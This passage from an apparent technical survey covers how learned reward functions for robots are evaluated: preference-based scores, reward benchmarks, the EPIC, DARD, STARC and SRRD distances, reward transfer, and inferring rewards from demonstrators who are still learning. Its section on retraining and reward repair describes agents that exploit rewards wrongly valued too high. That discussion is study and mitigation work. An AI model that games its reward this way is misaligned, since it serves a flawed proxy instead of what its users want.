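| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The policy coefficient clearly separates the rewards, but the comparison puts the trajectory coefficient at a disadvantage. All its pairs compare a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, and there are only five pairs for each grid-world task and 50 for HalfCheetah. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of trajectories, because a narrow selection can hide a reward's faults. The trajectory coefficient might also have separated these rewards if a person had ranked more varied trajectories.

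Whether the policy coefficient still measures agreement with people depends on the assumption about the expert. A person picks one trajectory from each pair, and the algorithm fills in the rest. But the preferred trajectory only has to be better than the other one in its pair. If the laptop's owner picks the straight route over one that causes a spill, the straight route goes in the expert pile, even though she would rather have the detour. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because trained agents, rather than people, supplied both piles.

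An exact update can make the policy worse under the true reward, although Wang and colleagues also claim that each one improves it. Suppose the detour earns 0 points, and a tight route past the laptop earns 10 if the arm doesn't spill the coffee and −10 if it does. The expert never spills. The current policy chooses each route half the time and spills on 99% of its tight routes, so it averages −4.9. Since the expert would do well on the tight route, an update with $\alpha=20$ raises the chance of choosing it to 62%. The chance of spilling on it falls only to 97%, so the average drops to −5.9. The true reward would then score lower for ranking these two policies correctly. Its near-perfect scores in the experiments suggest that this was rare in those tasks.

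The coefficient is therefore best seen as a test of agreement with an algorithm's extrapolation from a person's choices. It is most convincing when the preferred trajectories are good demonstrations. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score applies only to the situations those trajectories cover, and that the estimate of $Q_E$ becomes unreliable when comparisons are scarce.

### Benchmarks for general-purpose robot rewards

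Some newer reward models, meant to work for many robots and tasks, take a video and a written instruction and give a score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tests 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes, each with a human-verified score from 1 to 5 for how much of the task the robot completed. It measures error as the average absolute difference between the model's score and the verified one. No model did well on every kind of task. In three simulated tasks, more accurate scores correlated with better policies after training (r = 0.83). *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) adds comparisons between trajectories to the training data, but generates them without asking people for preferences. For example, a successful demonstration is ranked above a failed attempt, and a normal video above one that runs partly backwards. It evaluates its model by rank correlation and by how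 well the model separates successful trajectories from worse ones, including in six scenes outside the training data.

Both yardsticks measure task progress and success. People checked the scores in the RoboReward benchmark, but they judged how far the robot got, not whether they liked how it got there. An arm that carries coffee over the laptop and one that goes around it could both get a 5. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of progress-based rewards in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They let people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare trajectories on each one. Across six tasks, the resulting policies did 38 percentage points better than methods based on sparse rewards or a single overall preference. A progress score stays meaningful when tastes change because it depends only on whether the cup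 reaches the other side of the desk, but this also means it can't show that the owner now wants a different route.

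## Using a learned reward in a new environment or with a new agent

Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but her robot has learned that A is best, C second best and B worst. While the robot can reach A, it does what she wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome she likes least. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain why good behaviour in training doesn't prove that a learned reward is right. On the laptop owner's desk, A could be taking the detour, B waiting until she moves the laptop, and C carrying the coffee over the keyboard. The arm takes the detour every day until a pile of books blocks it, and then carries the coffee over the keyboard instead of waiting.

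A good reward can also look bad when training fails, so Gleave and colleagues compare the learned reward with the true one directly, without training an agent. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, works for neural network rewards, unlike weight similarity.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

We can't just subtract one reward's numbers from the other's, because potential shaping, described in the first section, can change every number and leave the best policies the same. EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form that is identical for all shaped versions of it. Write $m(s)$ for the average reward of moves that start at state $s$, when the action and the next state are both random, and $\bar m$ for the average of $m$ over random starting states. The canonical form is

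$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the reward of every move that starts at $s$, so it lowers $m(s)$ by the same amount. Subtracting $m(s)$ therefore cancels $\Phi(s)$, and adding $\gamma\,m(s')$ cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$. The last term removes the remaining constant.

For example, suppose the arm moves between two spots, "near" and "far", and $\gamma=0.5$. The original reward gives 1 point for every move that ends at the far spot. The shaped version uses a potential of 0 for near and 4 for far.

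| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| near to near | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| near to far | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| far to near | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| far to far | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward averages 1.5 for moves that start at near, −2.5 for moves that start at far, and −0.5 overall. For the move from near to far, the canonical value is therefore $3+0.5\times(-2.5)-1.5-0.5\times(-0.5)=0.5$.

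The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions. The distribution that supplies the sample is called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D_{EPIC}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. In the example, the two columns of raw rewards have a correlation of only 0.6, which would give a distance of 0.45, but the canonical rewards match exactly, so the distance is 0.

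Gleave and colleagues also compared reward functions by correlating their total rewards over whole episodes, which resembles the ranking scores in the previous section. When episodes started from random positions, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. Random starting positions can also distort the ranking scores.

EPIC can also distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards with the same best route past a cliff and found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them. The difference matters if the ground becomes slippery, because under one of the rewards it is then worth taking a 1-point penalty to keep away from a fall that carries a 4-point penalty.

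### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the best policy for the true reward $R$:

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{EPIC}(R,\hat R).$$

The term $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two best policies make. If one of these policies makes a transition with probability 20% at some point, and that transition has probability 0.1% under the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 200. If the transition has probability zero under that distribution, no value of $K$ is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

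The canonical form doesn't depend on how the environment works, so the limit also holds in untested environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes the moves the robot will make there. This is a much stronger guarantee than any test of behaviour can give, but the limit is usually too loose to be useful. For example, in a grid with nine states and four actions, sampling all transitions equally keeps $K$ to at most 324. If $K$ is 324, $\gamma=0.99$, every reward is between −1 and 1, and $\lVert R\rVert_2=1$, the theorem limits regret to 518,400 times the distance. Regret can't exceed 200 points in such a task anyway, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only if the distance is below about 0.0004. None of the learned rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment had a distance close to that low.

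A large distance between rewards, however, may do no harm. If an environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, and the reward depends only on the agent's state, every policy earns the same reward on average, so regret is zero for any learned reward. Gleave and colleagues conclude from this that no distance between rewards can set a lower limit on regret in every environment.

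### A maze with a moved wall

Their main experiment used a simulated maze in which a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from simulated data: one by fitting the true reward's values directly, one from comparisons, and two from demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and an agent together. They also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the distance measures fail. It is identical to the true reward except at a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

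They then trained new agents on each reward, first in the original maze and then in one where the wall had been moved to block the old routes. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for three coverage distributions, all sampled in the original maze. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
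|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, the distance clearly separates the two that worked after the wall moved from the two that didn't. It is less informative about small differences. The reward learned from comparisons was further from the true reward than the fitted reward was, but agents trained on it did better in the new maze and also beat agents trained on the true reward. This may be due to luck in training.

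This is weaker evidence about new environments than it seems, because every reward that failed in the new maze had already failed in the old one when a new agent trained on it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the distance on the problem that motivated it, a reward that works until the environment changes, as in the example of A, B and C.

Mirage shows how strongly the measured distance depends on the coverage distribution. The expert almost never goes near the false goal, so the distance is almost zero on the expert's moves, even though agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only the mixture of expert and random moves revealed the problem. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions, and they point out that any black-box test of a reward can check only the transitions it samples. They also knew where Mirage's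 false goal was, whereas a researcher testing a learned reward doesn't know whether it has one.

### Ignoring the environment or depending on it

EPIC's averages pair each state with random next states, so they include moves that can't happen, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's values for such moves are arbitrary, because nothing in its training data resembled them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore introduces a distance called DARD with a different canonical form:

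$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m_T(s')-m_T(s)-\gamma\,n(s,s').$$

Here $m_T(s)$ is the average reward of possible moves from $s$, and $n(s,s')$ is the average reward for going from a state that can follow $s$ to one that can follow $s'$. The second average includes some impossible moves, but they are close to possible ones.

One of the paper's tests used Reacher, the simulated arm from the previous section. The distances here use random actions as the coverage distribution.

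| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped true reward, with random noise for impossible moves | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to shaped true values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the reward learned from comparisons as closest to the true reward, although that reward produced by far the worst agent. DARD ranks the rewards correctly, but its distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 between the last two rows while the return falls by 60%, so the size of the distance is a poor predictor of how bad the agent will be.

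DARD needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. In most of the tests, a learned model worked nearly as well as an exact one. DARD becomes unreliable when all the moves available from a state have almost the same reward, as they do when a robot acts in tiny time steps and its reward rises smoothly towards a goal. Small errors in the learned reward then outweigh the real differences between moves.

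The more basic limitation is that DARD assumes the environment will stay roughly the same. The first reward in the table has a DARD distance of zero only because its noise is confined to impossible moves. If a new motor lets the owner's arm make movements that were impossible before, the learned reward's arbitrary values for those movements will start to affect what the arm does. EPIC's sensitivity to impossible moves is a flaw when the environment is fixed, but it helps guard against this problem when the environment may change.

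*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further and removes all differences between rewards that don't affect how they rank policies in a given environment. These include shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep the average the same. Suppose a tight route past the laptop ends in a spill 10% of the time. One reward gives 2 points for a clean delivery and −8 for a spill, and another gives 1 point either way. Both average 1 point, so if they are otherwise identical, they rank all policies alike and the STARC distance between them is zero.

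There are many STARC distances. The one that Skalse and colleagues mostly test uses the canonical form

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')-V^{\pi}(s)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{S'}$ averages over the states that action $a$ can lead to, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that a fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, can expect from state $s$. The formula measures how much better it is to take action $a$ and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The remaining steps scale each canonical reward to a standard size and measure how far apart the two are.

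Skalse and colleagues define worst-case regret as the largest loss of true reward from switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high, expressed as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. For any environment with finitely many states and actions, they prove that this share lies between two fixed multiples of the STARC distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Each STARC distance is specific to one environment, so this doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues. In the environment where the agent's actions have no effect, the STARC distance between any two rewards for being in particular places is zero.

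They also criticise the EPIC limit for comparing regret with the overall size of the reward. If the best and worst policies differ by 1 point, then 1 point is the largest possible loss, but it looks negligible next to a reward of size 100, even if most of that size comes from moves no policy makes.

In small, randomly generated problems, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. This is a real improvement, but the test favours measures that use the environment's dynamics, because it calculated regret and distance in the same environment.

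Estimates of STARC distance can be poor in larger environments. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite, so the order was right. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise makes the estimates too large, but the estimate for the opposite reward was too small, since the correct value is 2. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both the overestimate and the underestimate, because they pull every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. A researcher could use such estimates to rank several rewards but not to decide whether one is good enough.

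A distance that depends on the environment can miss differences between rewards that appear in a new environment, as the two rewards for the tight route show. Their distance was zero in the old environment, but in a more cluttered room, where the arm spills half the time, the first reward averages −3 points for the tight route and the second still averages 1. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because researchers can calculate the distance with transitions from the new environment. That is the best option if they know where the robot is going and can simulate it. Otherwise, EPIC with broad coverage is safer, although it produces false alarms about moves that will never happen.

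### When most transitions are missing

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, look at a more practical difficulty. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can move directly between fewer than 400 of them. If the reward is available only for recorded moves, most of the values in EPIC's averages are missing.

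In a test that applied random shaping to the same simple reward 1,000 times, the canonical value of one move was the same each time when every transition was available. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Gaps in the data can therefore make equivalent rewards appear far apart.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), takes its averages mostly over states that actually follow one another in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, so they add four more averages to cancel it. Their main robustness theorem assumes that hardly any of these successor states are missing. SRRD gains stability but needs more computation than EPIC. With batches of 1,000 samples, EPIC takes on the order of a million operations, while SRRD and DARD take on the order of a billion. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to the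 amount of computation STARC needs, since calculating $V^{\pi}$ can take nearly as much work as training an agent, which these distances were supposed to avoid.

SRRD follows the dynamics of the recorded data, so it is better suited to comparing rewards in a familiar environment than to predicting what happens in a new one. It also can't detect a false goal in a part of the maze that the data don't cover.

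All four distances also need something to compare the learned reward with. Yu and colleagues recommend them for datasets that contain true rewards, which rules out most real users. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in from a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward within 0.10 of the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true one. But nobody can measure how far the stand-in is from a real person's true reward, and the 0.05 limit would no longer hold if her preferences changed. Another suggestion is to learn several rewards by different methods and trust the largest group that agree, but methods that share a wrong assumption could make the same mistake.

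### Learning from more than one environment

Researchers can also try to collect data that make a reward transferable. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in some range. As the first section explained, demonstrations from a single environment usually can't guarantee a disentangled reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for many models of how a demonstrator acts, they also can't guarantee that the reward transfers to an agent with a different discount factor, such as one that looks further ahead than the demonstrator did.

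Data from a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. The owner took the detour on the original desk, where it was 1 metre longer, which showed only that her penalty $w$ is above 0.5 per second. If she steers straight across on a larger desk, where the detour is 3 metres longer, $w$ must be below 1.5. The arm can then predict what she would do on any desk where avoiding the same 2 seconds above the laptop adds less than 1 metre or more than 3 metres to the path.

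*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations from two experts with the same reward are enough to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics, provided the experts' environments differ sufficiently. One expert can be enough if the new environment differs only slightly from the old one. The paper also analyses learning from a finite number of demonstrations, whereas earlier work assumed full knowledge of the experts' policies.

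Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so the choice of environments matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect some demonstrations in each available environment to estimate the reward roughly. Their algorithm then picks the environments that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove a guarantee for transfer to any dynamics, and how fast the estimate improves doesn't depend on how many environments are available. These results assume that the expert wants the same thing everywhere. If the owner is more careful at work than at home, demonstrations from both places would give the algorithm contradictory evidence about a single reward.

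### Training a new agent on the old reward

A learned reward can also fail in its original environment when a different agent uses it. Testing the reward on held-out choices offers little protection, because the test covers only the sort of behaviour in the test set, and Skalse and colleagues point out that optimising a reward leads to different behaviour. Suppose a robot arm can take 1,000 routes, and the learned reward orders 999 of them perfectly but ranks the worst route first. The reward is wrong about only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs, which makes it 99.8% accurate, but an arm that maximises it always takes the worst route.

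An agent that trains while the reward is still changing may never discover such a route. In the maze, for example, the agents trained alongside the two AIRL rewards had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards in the same maze got −27.3 and −30.7.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) examined this problem for rewards learned from comparisons. They froze the learned reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and scored both the new and original agents with the true reward. The result matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a different agent, such as one with a better learning algorithm.

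McKinney and colleagues first used HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. A simulated user, whose errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, answered 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward, making 50 new agents per amount.

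With more training, the original agents earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. A researcher who looked only at the original agents would have preferred the learned rewards that were worst for new agents.

The likely reason is the mix of clips. An agent trained for 8 million steps practises for about 160,000 steps between rounds of questions, compared with 20,000 for an agent trained for 1 million. The agent with more practice soon runs well, so nearly all its comparisons are between clips of good running. McKinney and colleagues found that the clips in a dataset from one 8-million-step run were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run were spread more evenly. They suggest that the reward network then fits good running closely but is a poor guide to clumsy movement.

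The original agent can cope with this because it no longer needs that guidance. It learned to get moving from earlier versions of the reward, and its policy retains this, so the latest version only has to help it run a little better. A new agent starts with random movements and has only the final reward to learn from, because the researchers didn't keep the earlier versions. Christiano and colleagues had found the reverse problem in Pong, where clips from the start of training weren't enough on their own.

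This explanation fits the data, but McKinney and colleagues didn't test it separately, for example by adding more clips of clumsy movement to the datasets from long training. The HalfCheetah experiment also doesn't show whether the best policy under the frozen reward is bad or just hard for a new agent to find. A better training algorithm might solve the problem if the policy is only hard to find, but would make things worse if the policy is bad.

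### Two rooms and five networks

Their second experiment settles that question for a simpler environment, because they calculated the new agent's policy directly instead of relying on trial and error. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns true reward for staying in the inside room. They collected 2,500 comparisons for each learned reward and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

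With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The original agents had spent most of their time in the inside room, so few comparisons covered the other room. The networks sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than anything inside, and the new agents went to those squares.

McKinney and colleagues then used the average of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons. Every new agent now did at least as well as the original one. The networks tend to make different mistakes where they have no data, so averaging reduces falsely high rewards. If one network gives a square 15 points and the other four give it 0, the average is 3, well below a true reward of 10. Averaging wouldn't help if all five networks made the same mistake.

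The original agents performed about as well with one network as with five, so watching them would not have revealed the improvement. The result may not carry over to harder tasks, since McKinney and colleagues didn't try averaging networks for any of the HalfCheetah rewards.

In a third environment, an even smaller grid, they also measured the EPIC distance. After 400,000 steps of practice, the learned rewards began to move away from the true reward, but the new agents did no worse. This fits Gleave and colleagues' argument that a reward can get worse by this measure without causing any regret in a particular environment. A researcher who can run both tests learns more than from either alone, because retraining shows what an agent will do with the reward in the tested environment, and the distance can point to errors that might matter in other environments.

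A real user has no true reward to score the new agent with, but she can compare its behaviour with the old agent's. Suppose the laptop's owner upgrades her robot arm's software, the new version trains on the stored reward, and she dislikes the result. If she still likes what the old version does on the same desk, the problem is more likely to be the stored reward or the new training than a change in her preferences.

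### Looking for the errors first

Since a new agent is likely to find whatever the reward wrongly overvalues, researchers can look for those places during reward learning. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a handwritten reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{proxy}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, the algorithm computes a policy that maximises the current reward, then collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, which may be a simple rule or an older controller. In the example with 1,000 routes, a random pair includes the overvalued route only 0.2% of the time. This method would select that route immediately, and the owner would prefer almost any other.

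When the handwritten reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, the algorithm can fix it by raising the reward of the preferred trajectory or lowering that of the rejected one. It favours lowering, because in most known cases of agents exploiting a reward, the reward was too high somewhere. Where the handwritten reward already ranks a pair as the person does, the algorithm keeps the correction close to zero. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, in case the handwritten reward is wrong in some other way.

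On a set of benchmarks where agents exploit flawed rewards, this method needed far fewer comparisons to reach good performance than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated user that follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the tests don't show how well people would judge these trajectories. The search also covers only behavior that is possible in the environment where it is run. If books later block the detour, the best policy under the repaired reward may be one that was never compared with any other.

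## Demonstrators who are still learning

The demonstrations in the previous section came from experts, who act the same way while the environment stays the same. Most people who teach a robot are not experts. The laptop's owner may drag the cup over the keyboard in the morning and steer it around the keyboard by the afternoon, without caring any more about the laptop. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) studied how an algorithm can infer a fixed reward from someone whose behaviour changes because she is learning.

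### A model of the learner

Giles and Chan describe a learner by two functions. The policy function $F$ turns her current beliefs, stored as parameters $w$, into a policy. The update function $L$ revises those beliefs after each trajectory $\tau$:

$$\pi_i=F(w_i),\qquad w_{i+1}=L(w_i,\tau_i).$$

In the simulations, the learner's beliefs are a table $\hat Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total reward following each action in each state. The estimates start at zero. The learner picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta\hat Q(s,a)}$, where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices, and then moves her estimates towards a target. For a "direct evaluation" learner, the target is the total reward she went on to collect. For a "Q-learning" learner, it is the immediate reward plus her own estimate for the next state. A number $\lambda$ between 0 (Q-learning) and 1 (direct evaluation)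 mixes the two.

The observing algorithm sees the learner's states and actions but not her rewards. It keeps a list of candidate rewards and simulates a learner for each one. When a new demonstration arrives, it calculates how likely each simulated learner was to take those actions and adjusts the probability of each candidate reward accordingly. It then calculates the rewards each simulated learner would have received on that trajectory and updates that learner's table. A candidate becomes more probable if its simulated learner's behaviour changes in the same way as the real learner's.

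Giles and Chan compared these learners with a noisy expert, who knows the environment from the start and picks actions by applying the same formula to their true values.

### What a beginner's choices reveal

Suppose the owner can carry her coffee along a detour, over the laptop, or past a wobbly lamp. Two candidate rewards both give the detour 10 points. The first gives the laptop route 8 points and the lamp route 0, and the second reverses these scores. An expert who never errs takes the detour under either reward, so her demonstrations don't show which of the other routes she would prefer if the detour were blocked. A beginner who hasn't thought of the detour tries the laptop route, then the lamp route, and then returns to the laptop route. If she would return to it 88% of the time under the first reward and 12% under the second, that choice raises the probability of the first reward from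 50% to 88%.

Giles and Chan's example has two actions, which we can think of as buttons. Button A gives an apple with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise a banana, and button B does the reverse. Suppose the demonstrator's favourite fruit is worth 1 point to her and the other −1, and $\beta=1$. If the buttons are reliable ($\epsilon=0$), an expert who likes apples presses A 88% of the time. With $\epsilon=0.4$ this falls to 60%, and with $\epsilon=0.5$ she presses at random because the buttons are equivalent.

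A learner's first press is random and reveals nothing about her preferences. Suppose she gets an apple and takes its value as her estimate for that button. She then presses it again 73% of the time if she likes apples and 27% if she doesn't. These figures don't depend on $\epsilon$, because she is reacting to the fruit she got. Her choices are therefore more informative than the expert's when the buttons are unreliable, and less informative when they are reliable. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the fruit she gets is pure luck, so her second press would also reveal nothing if she knew that the buttons were random.

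### Three simulated environments

The experiments measure mutual information, the amount by which the demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the reward $\theta$:

$$M=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid\tau_0,\dots,\tau_n).$$

Here $H$ is entropy. With 25 equally likely rewards, the uncertainty is 4.64 bits. If the demonstrations leave five of them equally likely, 2.32 bits remain, so the demonstrations provided the other 2.32 bits.

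| Environment | Candidate rewards | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous problem with 4 states and 3 actions | 4 | 10, with 500 demonstrations each | the learner fully revealed the true reward at $\beta=5$, the expert revealed nothing |
| 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares | 25 | 150 | the learner could reveal more at $\beta=2$, the expert revealed more at $\beta=10$ |
| Random problems with 3 to 6 states | 16 | 200, with 200 demonstrations each | the Q-learning learner revealed less per demonstration but more in total |

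In the ambiguous problem, the four rewards differ only by potential shaping, described in the first section, so even a noisy expert acts identically under all of them. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 under one reward, and −3 and −4 under a shaped version. With $\beta=1$, the expert picks the better action 73% of the time in both cases. A learner whose estimates start at zero will probably repeat that action after gaining 1 point, but she repeats it only 5% of the time after losing 3. An observer can tell the two rewards apart because she compares her results with zero. A real person may start with other expectations, which the observer would have to know. Knowing which of the four rewards is true wouldn't help a robot in that environment, but it could help if the robot moved to one where actions have different effects.

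The random problems are better evidence that learners can be more useful than experts. Giles and Chan explain that the expert repeatedly shows what a nearly optimal demonstration looks like, which is informative. The learner's many changes in behaviour show how much she liked each thing she tried. Each change is less informative, but in most of the random problems the learner had revealed more in total than the expert within about 30 demonstrations.

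### Mistaking a learner for an expert

Giles and Chan also tested observers with the wrong model of the demonstrator in the grid. One observer treated a Q-learning demonstrator as a noisy expert, and another treated a noisy expert as a Q-learner. After 181 demonstrations with $\beta=2$, the average probability that each assigned to the true reward was barely above its starting 4%. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading. The learner's later ones were easier to interpret because by then she was acting more like the expert the observer expected.

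This measure is strict because it gives credit only for identifying the exact reward out of 25 possibilities. An observer that inferred values of 3 and 4 for the two reward squares when the true values were 2 and 4 would score zero, although a robot using that estimate might take much the same path. The experiment shows that the wrong model prevents the observer from identifying the reward, but it doesn't measure the resulting regret.

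The details of the learning rule mattered less. For a learner with $\lambda=0.5$, observers that assumed any $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. However, these are all variants of one rule with the same starting estimates, and the observer knew $\beta$.

Giles and Chan take the poor early results as support for letting people practise before researchers record their demonstrations. This is sensible if the algorithm assumes an expert demonstrator, but if it models learning well, the practice session may be the most informative part of the data.

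More data does not always correct the mistake. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) analyses a game in which a person repeatedly suggests one of several options whose average rewards she doesn't know. A robot then chooses an option, and only she observes the reward. If she is a noisy expert, the robot can safely follow her most frequent suggestion. But Chan and colleagues prove that if she is a learner who always suggests whatever has worked best so far, then in some games there is a positive probability that both settle permanently on a worse option. An early run of low rewards can lead her to stop suggesting the better option, and if the robot never tries it again, she cannot learn that it is better.

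They also show that a bad learner can be easy to help. Suppose every reward is 1 or 0, and she repeats an option after a 1 and switches after a 0. Alone, she would keep returning to bad options forever. But each option she suggests reveals the last reward to a robot that knows her rule, so the robot can do as well as the best strategy for someone who sees the rewards directly.

### How much the learning rule matters

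Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, worked out how precisely one learner's choices can reveal the rewards of the options she rejects. One of their simulated learners tries all the options in turn and drops an option once its average is clearly behind. She drops a terrible option early and a slightly inferior one late, so the moment of dropping reveals the gap. For the version of this learner that explores least, the estimate is

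$$\hat\Delta=2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $n$ is how often she tried the option. With 10,000 rounds and average rewards between 0 and 1, dropping an option after 200 tries implies a gap of 0.61, and dropping it after 2,000 tries implies 0.19. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and Guo and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. The more time a demonstrator wastes on inferior options, the more she reveals about them.

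Few people will try a bad route 200 times, and the method also depends on knowing the rule the learner follows. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the best. We can see which option she settled on, but not how much worse the others were, because the length of her trial period doesn't depend on those differences.

Similar assumptions appear in work on longer tasks. The observer in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) receives the learner's policy parameters, which no one can observe in a person. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid needing those parameters by estimating a policy from every 15 consecutive trajectories and inferring the reward from how the policies change. In a 7-by-7 grid, the first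 750 of 5,000 trajectories were enough to begin to show the shape of the reward. New agents trained on the reward learned from all 5,000 averaged 57.8 points, compared with 57.5 for agents trained on the true reward. The method still assumes that the learner improves by small gradient steps of a known size. That describes some algorithms well, but there is little reason to expect the laptop's owner to learn that way.

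### Real people learning to teach

Giles and Chan used only simulated demonstrators and say that their model may not suit human learning. More recent studies have measured how real people's teaching changes.

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 people to teach a robot arm to reach a point. Participants rated eight movements on a slider, and the robot learned from the ratings. Half the participants then practised with the ideal rating displayed beside their own, and half practised without it. The guided group's rating error fell by 83%, and the resulting error in the robot's movements fell by 89%. The unguided group showed no significant change. On a new task, reaching a line, the guided group's rating error fell by 64%, but the improvement in the robot's movements was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

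The goal stayed the same, so these people had not changed their minds about where the arm should go, but some of what they learned was a scoring convention. The ideal reward penalised large movements, so a movement that took the arm straight to the target could get the lowest score. A beginner who rated that movement highly may have reasonably preferred getting there quickly. The p-value for the 83% drop, about $10^{-13}$, is far smaller than ten people's before-and-after scores could produce, so the test apparently treated every rating as independent.

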